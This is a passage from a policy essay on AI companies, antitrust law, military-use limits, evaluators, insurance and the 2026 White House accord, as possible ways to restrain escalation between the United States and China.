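Even a small legal risk can discourage cooperation. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models already released. Felstead suspects they may have limited the tests this way because they feared regulators. The table lists his proposed solutions.

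| Change | Who acts | What it would protect | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Congress | Temporary pauses after a specific danger appears | Companies might prolong a pause to protect their market share |
| Copy the exemption for sharing information about cyber threats | Congress | Reports of incidents and dangerous capabilities | It would not cover a pause |
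| Issue new guidelines on cooperation between competitors | Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission | Joint safety research in good faith | A later administration could withdraw them, as regulators did with the old ones in December 2024 |
| Request a review of a specific plan | Companies and the Justice Department | That plan only | Private parties could still sue |

Only the first change would help much with a pause. Felstead (2025) notes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the companies can also work through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members share some safety information. The Forum's agreement could speed up warnings about an incident, but few details of how the agreement works are public.

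Antitrust law is much less of an obstacle to joint lobbying. Since 1961 the Supreme Court has generally protected competitors who petition the government together, so Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI could jointly ask the president not to send warships to the Taiwan Strait.

A joint refusal to sell to the Pentagon would be riskier. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington who had together refused to defend poor clients until the city raised their fees. AI developers could argue that they were seeking safety rather than money, and the Court has protected some political boycotts, but few general counsels would want to test that argument. Each company would be safer publishing its own limits on military use without consulting the others. If those limits were similar, the Pentagon would have fewer alternatives.

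Support for a coordinated slowdown grew in 2026. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July, and in September Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate its pace of progress, and for governments to cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", but Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. The two firm pledges concern evaluators, whom a company can admit without consulting its competitors. Coordinating the pace would need protection from antitrust law and is still only a proposal.

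### Would an American slowdown reassure China?

Powell's model gives some reason to think so. In the earlier example, a state attacks if it expects its rival's chance of winning to rise by more than 25 percentage points. Suppose American companies are 12 months ahead, and each month of that lead would eventually add 3 points to the United States' chance of winning. The expected rise is 36 points, so China has a reason to attack.

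If American companies paused for six months while Chinese ones kept working, the shift would fall to 18 points and the reason would disappear. If they paused for 21 months, China would be nine months ahead, and the United States would face a shift of 27 points against it. In this example, only pauses of about 4 to 20 months would keep both countries below the threshold. The real range is unknown, but a pause that ends with the two countries roughly level is safer than one that only changes which country leads.

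The pause would reassure Beijing only if Chinese officials could verify it. They might suspect the companies had moved their best work into a secret military project, and Sullivan's remark about traps suggests they would look for a trick. Electricity use is a rough check at best, because a data centre that has stopped training models still uses power to run old ones for customers. Inspectors could confirm no large training run was under way, but the company would have to let them tell Beijing.

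A slowdown might also undermine American support for diplomacy. Chan, quoted in The Straits Times, thinks Trump feels able to approve talks with China because he is confident of the American lead. Bessent said after the Shenzhen summit that American laboratories needed to keep that lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A pause by one country's companies therefore works best if it is short and invites a similar pause from the other side.

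### Limits on military use

Congress could give companies a protected right to refuse. Before signing a contract, a supplier would state which military uses it would not support. The government could then buy elsewhere but could not ban the company from unrelated work. To protect soldiers, the supplier would have to keep serving any operation already under way until a replacement was ready. This would make a refusal easier to defend than Musk's 2022 decision on Starlink, when Ukraine had no alternative.

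Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons wouldn't have stopped an ordinary attack ordered by a president. A limit that affected the decision to go to war might bar a model from new offensive operations that Congress hadn't authorised. Elected officials would still make the decision, which answers much of the objection that companies shouldn't have a veto.

Compliance would be hard to check, because the military runs its models on classified networks that the developer can't see. An inspector general or an auditor with a security clearance would have to check instead. The Pentagon could also choose a supplier without such terms.

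### Evaluators and disclosure

Besides testing whether a model is safe, outside evaluators with access to a company's records could confirm within hours where a group of agents came from, or that the company was observing a pause. An incident channel would be more credible if it carried these findings as well as a government's denial.

A company that chooses and pays its evaluators can also replace them, and a confidentiality agreement may prevent them from warning anyone abroad. Beijing might not trust American evaluators anyway. Specialists from a country that both the United States and China deal with, such as Singapore, would be more convincing, but the Pentagon would worry about what else they might learn.

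Better disclosure would help outsiders judge what companies want. American accounting rules require a listed company to report when one customer, such as the federal government, provides at least 10 per cent of its revenue, but frontier developers earn far less than that from defence. Companies that lobby in Washington must report each quarter how much they spent and which issues they raised, but not which side they took, so a filing that mentions Taiwan doesn't show whether the company lobbied for or against sending warships.

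Congress or the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates listed companies, could require AI companies to publish their total defence revenue and their positions on export controls and military action. Auditors could check the revenue, though governments would insist on leaving out some classified contracts. Executives might respond by saying less to officials in writing. Disclosure also wouldn't show how much the president cared about the companies' losses, and uncertainty about that led to war in the earlier bargaining example.

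### Separate data centres

Cloud companies could keep military work in separate buildings to weaken Iran's argument for attacking their data centres. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions already requires states to keep civilian property away from military targets as far as they can. China has joined the protocol, but the United States and Iran have never ratified it.

A cloud company would promise never to move military work into its civilian data centers, even when its military ones were full. An independent auditor could check the customer list without publishing it, and the company could then give other governments the locations of the data centers that passed. If the company secretly made even one exception, those governments could no longer rely on its assurances. An enemy might still attack the civilian data centers to damage the economy.

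Separating military from civilian data centres would protect civilians, but it could weaken commercial restraint. If companies expected their civilian data centres to survive a war, they would have less reason to oppose one. Separation is still worth doing, because protecting services such as hospital records matters more than giving companies like Amazon a stronger motive to lobby against war.

Trump has suggested a different way to keep American data centres out of foreign wars. KJZZ reports that on 20 November he said he would not allow American companies to build them abroad. Enforcing this would leave fewer targets near Iran, but foreign governments would also have less American investment to lose.

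### Insurance against war

Higher insurance premiums could give owners a large financial reason to support diplomacy. Suppose a data centre worth $10 billion has a 0.5 per cent chance of destruction each year. A fair annual premium would be $50 million. If tension between governments raises the chance to 2 per cent, the premium rises to $200 million, and the owner could save $150 million a year if relations improved to their earlier level. Lenders could make this cover a condition of their loans, and regulators could publish average premiums to show officials and voters how much escalation adds to the cost of insurance.

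Private insurers won't cover the worst case, a war between major powers. Property policies usually exclude war, and standard war cover for ships ends automatically if war breaks out between any two of Britain, the United States, France, Russia and China. Investors in a data centre can therefore pay rising premiums for the risk of Iranian drone attacks, but the risk of a war between the United States and China has almost no market price.

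A government could offer to cover that risk, as the United States has shared insurers' losses from terrorism since 2002. But if it charged too little, it would remove the incentive that made insurance useful. Insurers may also withdraw cover when a crisis begins, and by then it is too late for higher premiums to prompt owners to lobby. Insurance is most likely to work during long periods of moderate tension, when owners can choose between paying more and pressing for diplomacy.

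### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump described it as morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court.

The auditor could help keep the peace if the government let it investigate incidents that affected other countries and report on them quickly. A board committee would at least make a few directors responsible for hearing bad news. But these measures deal with how companies control their own systems. They don't protect a company that refuses military work, and they don't make owners lose money when tension between states rises.

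The accord also leaves the antitrust problem unsolved. In 1940 the Supreme Court refused to excuse oil companies that had fixed prices with the apparent approval of government officials, so a president's encouragement does not exempt companies from antitrust law. Amazon and Microsoft, which own many of the data centres an enemy might attack, did not sign the accord. Beijing has little reason to be reassured by it, since American companies made the promise to their own president and can drop it whenever they like.

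### The minimum set

Commercial restraint doesn't need all of these measures. The table lists the minimum each link seems to require and how much of it was in place in early December 2026. Both the requirements and the assessments are judgements.

| Link | Minimum requirement | Exists | Promised | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stake | Both governments expect trade to continue if they keep the peace | A trade truce until 10 January 2027 | Further talks | Stable rules on chips and minerals |
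| Preference | Owners pay for escalation before a war starts | Higher premiums in the Gulf | Nothing definite | A market price for a US-China war |
| Influence | Companies can refuse military uses and act together without punishment | The right to lobby jointly | Nothing definite | Protection for refusal and an antitrust exemption for pauses |
| State decision | Each government has some evidence that the other won't use AI to destroy it | The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons | Human control of major military operations and "joint guardrails" | Written terms and a way to check them |
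| Time | A warning reaches the other capital within hours | Some state reporting rules | The incident channel | A definition, named staff and fast national reporting |

The lack of fast reporting is probably the easiest gap to close, because the two governments wouldn't have to trust each other and each would benefit from knowing sooner what its own companies' agents had done.

The stake link may be the most fragile, although it looked the strongest when we considered only the size of the possible losses. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China threatened countermeasures in November after Washington tightened its chip controls, and that China's suspension of a ban on exporting gallium and other minerals to the United States was about to expire. Both governments could make trade more predictable by publishing their conditions for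 lifting each restriction. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, and the trade truce ends a few weeks later.

The influence link is weakest in China. Congress could protect an American company that refused military work, but no Chinese court is likely to protect Alibaba from the Communist Party. China would have to contribute mainly through agreements that its government has its own reasons to keep, such as those on predictable trade and a working incident channel.
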